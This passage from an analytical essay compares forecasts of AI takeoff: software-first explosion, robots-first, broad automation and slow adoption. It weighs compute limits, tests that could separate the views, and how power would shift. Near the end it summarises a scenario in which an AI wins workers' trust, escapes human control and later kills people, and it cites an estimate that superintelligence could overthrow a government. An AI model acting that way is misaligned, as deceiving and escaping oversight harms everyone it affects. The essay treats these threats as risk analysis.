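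The limit depends heavily on how fast robot-run industry grows. If that industry doubled every two years instead of every year, the thousandfold increase would take until 2054–2059. The post also assumes that a thousand times the compute would make each round a thousand times as fast, cutting a two-month round to about an hour and a half. The real speedup would probably be much smaller, because extra chips can shorten a training run only so far. The extra compute would be more useful for running many experiments at once.

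Readers challenged other parts of the timetable. One expected investors to pay for robot factories before the robots were profitable, as they did for data centres, and so predicted mass production a few years earlier. Another doubted that growth in compute would slow, because Nvidia is planning better chips and Google or Chinese firms could make up for any shortage. The author replied that transistors no longer shrink much, so total computing power cannot grow much faster than the number of chip-printing machines.

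The least supported step is the claim that AI researchers who think hundreds of times as fast as people would have no great advantage in discovering a better way to learn. The author's evidence that such ideas can take a long time is that people needed more than 60 years to invent the Transformer. A reader objected that for much of that time no computer could have run a useful one. If so, the delay was due more to hardware than to the difficulty of the idea.

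### Broad automation

Erdil and Besiroglu worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu told Patel that talk of an intelligence explosion is "kind of like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Engines provided far more power, but growth also depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and on people moving to cities. He likewise expects very capable AI to be one of many things that have to improve together, along with supply chains and demand for new products.

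They still expect AI to cause explosive economic growth. When Patel described a desert city of robot factories that build more robot factories, Erdil called it much more plausible than a software-only singularity. He argued that the feedback loop is stronger when hardware grows along with software, and stronger still when AI systems also collect data from real use.

They based their 2025 dates on how quickly AI had gained major abilities as compute grew. Over about a decade, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten factors of ten. AI had gained roughly one major ability for every three of these, including complex games, fluent language and abstract reasoning. Besiroglu thought that several more abilities might be needed, such as staying coherent through a long project. But he saw room for only three or four more factors of ten before the cost became a sizeable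 share of world output, enough for about one more ability at the old rate.

They also think software progress depends on hardware, because the two have improved at similar rates, most new methods come from companies with a lot of chips, and several of the most important methods, including the Transformer, were ways of making better use of chips. Patel replied that two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had beaten Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that compute and good researchers can still be complements, since a badly managed company can waste its chips, but a well-managed company with too few chips won't get very far either.

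People who hold this view can disagree widely about dates. In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and his then colleague Matthew Barnett discussed whether AI would transform the economy mainly through superhuman researchers or through the automation of everyday tasks. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account, Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was 2055–2060, and Barnett's was 2035–2040.

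Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since moved towards earlier dates. In 2025 he expected AI to need until about 2045 just to automate remote work, but his median for full automation is now 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In the November debate, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that AI could achieve this with a fixed supply of compute and real-world data. They agreed that either probability is high enough to require a plan.

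### Adoption sets the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think its effects will depend more on regulation, professional habits, politics and organisational inertia. Narayanan and Kapoor published an earlier version of this argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

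Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They treat this as a reason to study how to make trials faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations, rather than as proof that medicine can't change quickly. The delays in their forecast are therefore partly a matter of choice.

They also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's results on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers, which most tests use. In their own first test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is useful evidence about whether AI can run a whole research project, but an AI company may not need good papers. The company can measure directly whether a change makes training cheaper, so automating the checkable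 part of research might be enough to speed up its progress.

The economic zones in *AI 2027* directly challenge the adoption view, because governments in the scenario build new factories under new rules instead of waiting for old firms to reorganise. Wartime conversion shows that industry can change quickly when a government insists. But wartime factories had a guaranteed buyer and a purpose that almost everyone accepted, so they are a better precedent for an arms race than for robots in hospitals and homes.

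Adoption could also come before an explosion and help cause it. *A 2032 takeoff story*, a scenario written in three days, moves from a "deployment race" in 2026–2028 to a 1% AI economy, and then to a 10% AI economy in 2030–2032.

### What would tell the forecasts apart

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as compute, from limits on automation, such as regulations and the time needed to build factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to overcome both quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu put more weight on the limits on AI progress, while Kapoor and colleagues put more on the limits on automation. Someone who takes both seriously would expect AI and the economy to improve each other gradually over decades.

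| Views compared | Premise in dispute | Observation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Software, then robots / Robots, then software explosion | AI researchers will soon find a way to learn without training a new model | Whether AI masters unfamiliar jobs within days, with no retraining |
| Software, then robots / Broad automation | Software can improve many times over on fixed compute and data | Whether software progress continues when growth in compute slows |
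| Software, then robots / Adoption | Governments and AI can bypass existing institutions | Whether new AI-run factories grow much faster than established firms that adopt AI |
| Robots, then software explosion / Broad automation | Automated training can supply any missing ability | Whether AI can train a successor, without human help, for a job it could not do itself |
| Robots, then software explosion / Adoption | Industry can convert to robots within three to five years | How fast robot production rises once robots are profitable in many jobs |
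| Broad automation / Adoption | Widespread automation leads to explosive growth | Whether output surges in industries where AI can already do most of the work |

Some of these observations would come too late to be useful. Companies are still adding chips quickly, so nobody can see how fast software would improve without the new ones. A slowdown in the buildout would be a good test, and *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* expects one after 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects the decisive events before then.

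Evidence that already exists inside companies could help sooner. Besiroglu said some AI companies have several teams training models with different amounts of staff and compute, and he wanted the companies to publish the results. Those results might still not settle the question, because no company gives a team thirty times as much labour but the same compute, which is roughly what an explosion would involve.

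Video games offer a simpler test. In 2025 Besiroglu said that an AI able to finish a newly released game, with no guides to learn from, would change his forecast substantially. Erdil now expects that by next year AI will beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If AI masters games but not laundry, physical work probably needs something more than general learning ability. If it masters both in the same year, the lag between software and robots would look much shorter, at least for simple tasks.

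The date AGI arrives would also be evidence about the order of the steps. In 2025, Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI came in 2027, and Besiroglu, a leading sceptic of the idea, answered "quite high". Compute would not have grown much by then, so most of the progress would have to have come from software.

### Power, dependence on people, and warning

If software comes first, power goes to whoever has the most compute and the best AI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute in August 2027 and China has 10%. China's AI is only two months behind, but it makes research 10 times as fast while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times as fast, so the gap tends to widen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there might be one to five companies like OpenBrain, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything.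 *AI 2027* warns that a small group with full control of the AIs could keep power without having to obey the law or listen to the public or its former allies.

If industry comes first, AI companies would have to share power with whoever owns the factories, mines and power stations, and with the governments that let them build. Countries that make many robots would gain the most. A reader of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* reported that China buys about 85% of humanoids, but three-quarters of Chinese demand comes from education and research, so these sales do not yet show industrial strength. On the adoption view, hospitals, regulators, professions and voters keep more power because AI needs their cooperation for longer.

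People would have some protection as long as AI systems depended on them to run power stations and make chips. Asterisk published a debate on when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks this ability is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thinks AI may never have it.

But people could lose control while AI still needs them. In the scenario's darker ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, but the AI doesn't kill them until mid-2030, when it has enough robots. For those two and a half years it depends on human workers, who cooperate because the pay is good and the AI seems trustworthy. The AI's dependence on people protects them only if they realise they should withhold their labour and can agree to do it.

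AI may also be dangerous without robots. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Speaking as a private citizen, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows its development.

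The timetable in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* changes this danger. It forecasts that robots will be able to run industry by 2034–2039 and that, in the slow case, superintelligence will arrive several years later. The superintelligence would then never need people to do physical work for it, but people would have had a decade or more to watch robots spread and decide who should control them.

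A software explosion would give much less warning, because it would happen inside a few companies. The public already sees new AI capabilities months after the developers do. At the pace the scenario gives for September 2027, a three-month delay would hide algorithmic progress that would take more than twelve years at the old rate. New factories are much harder to hide, but in this sequence they appear only after superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues therefore want developers to pause or substantially slow down before AI can replace their researchers, and they want an international agreement to follow.

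On the adoption view, governments have longer to prepare for economic change but not necessarily for misuse. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so people could use them to cause harm long before most organisations learn to use them well. They think the most neglected defence is society's ability to withstand such harm.
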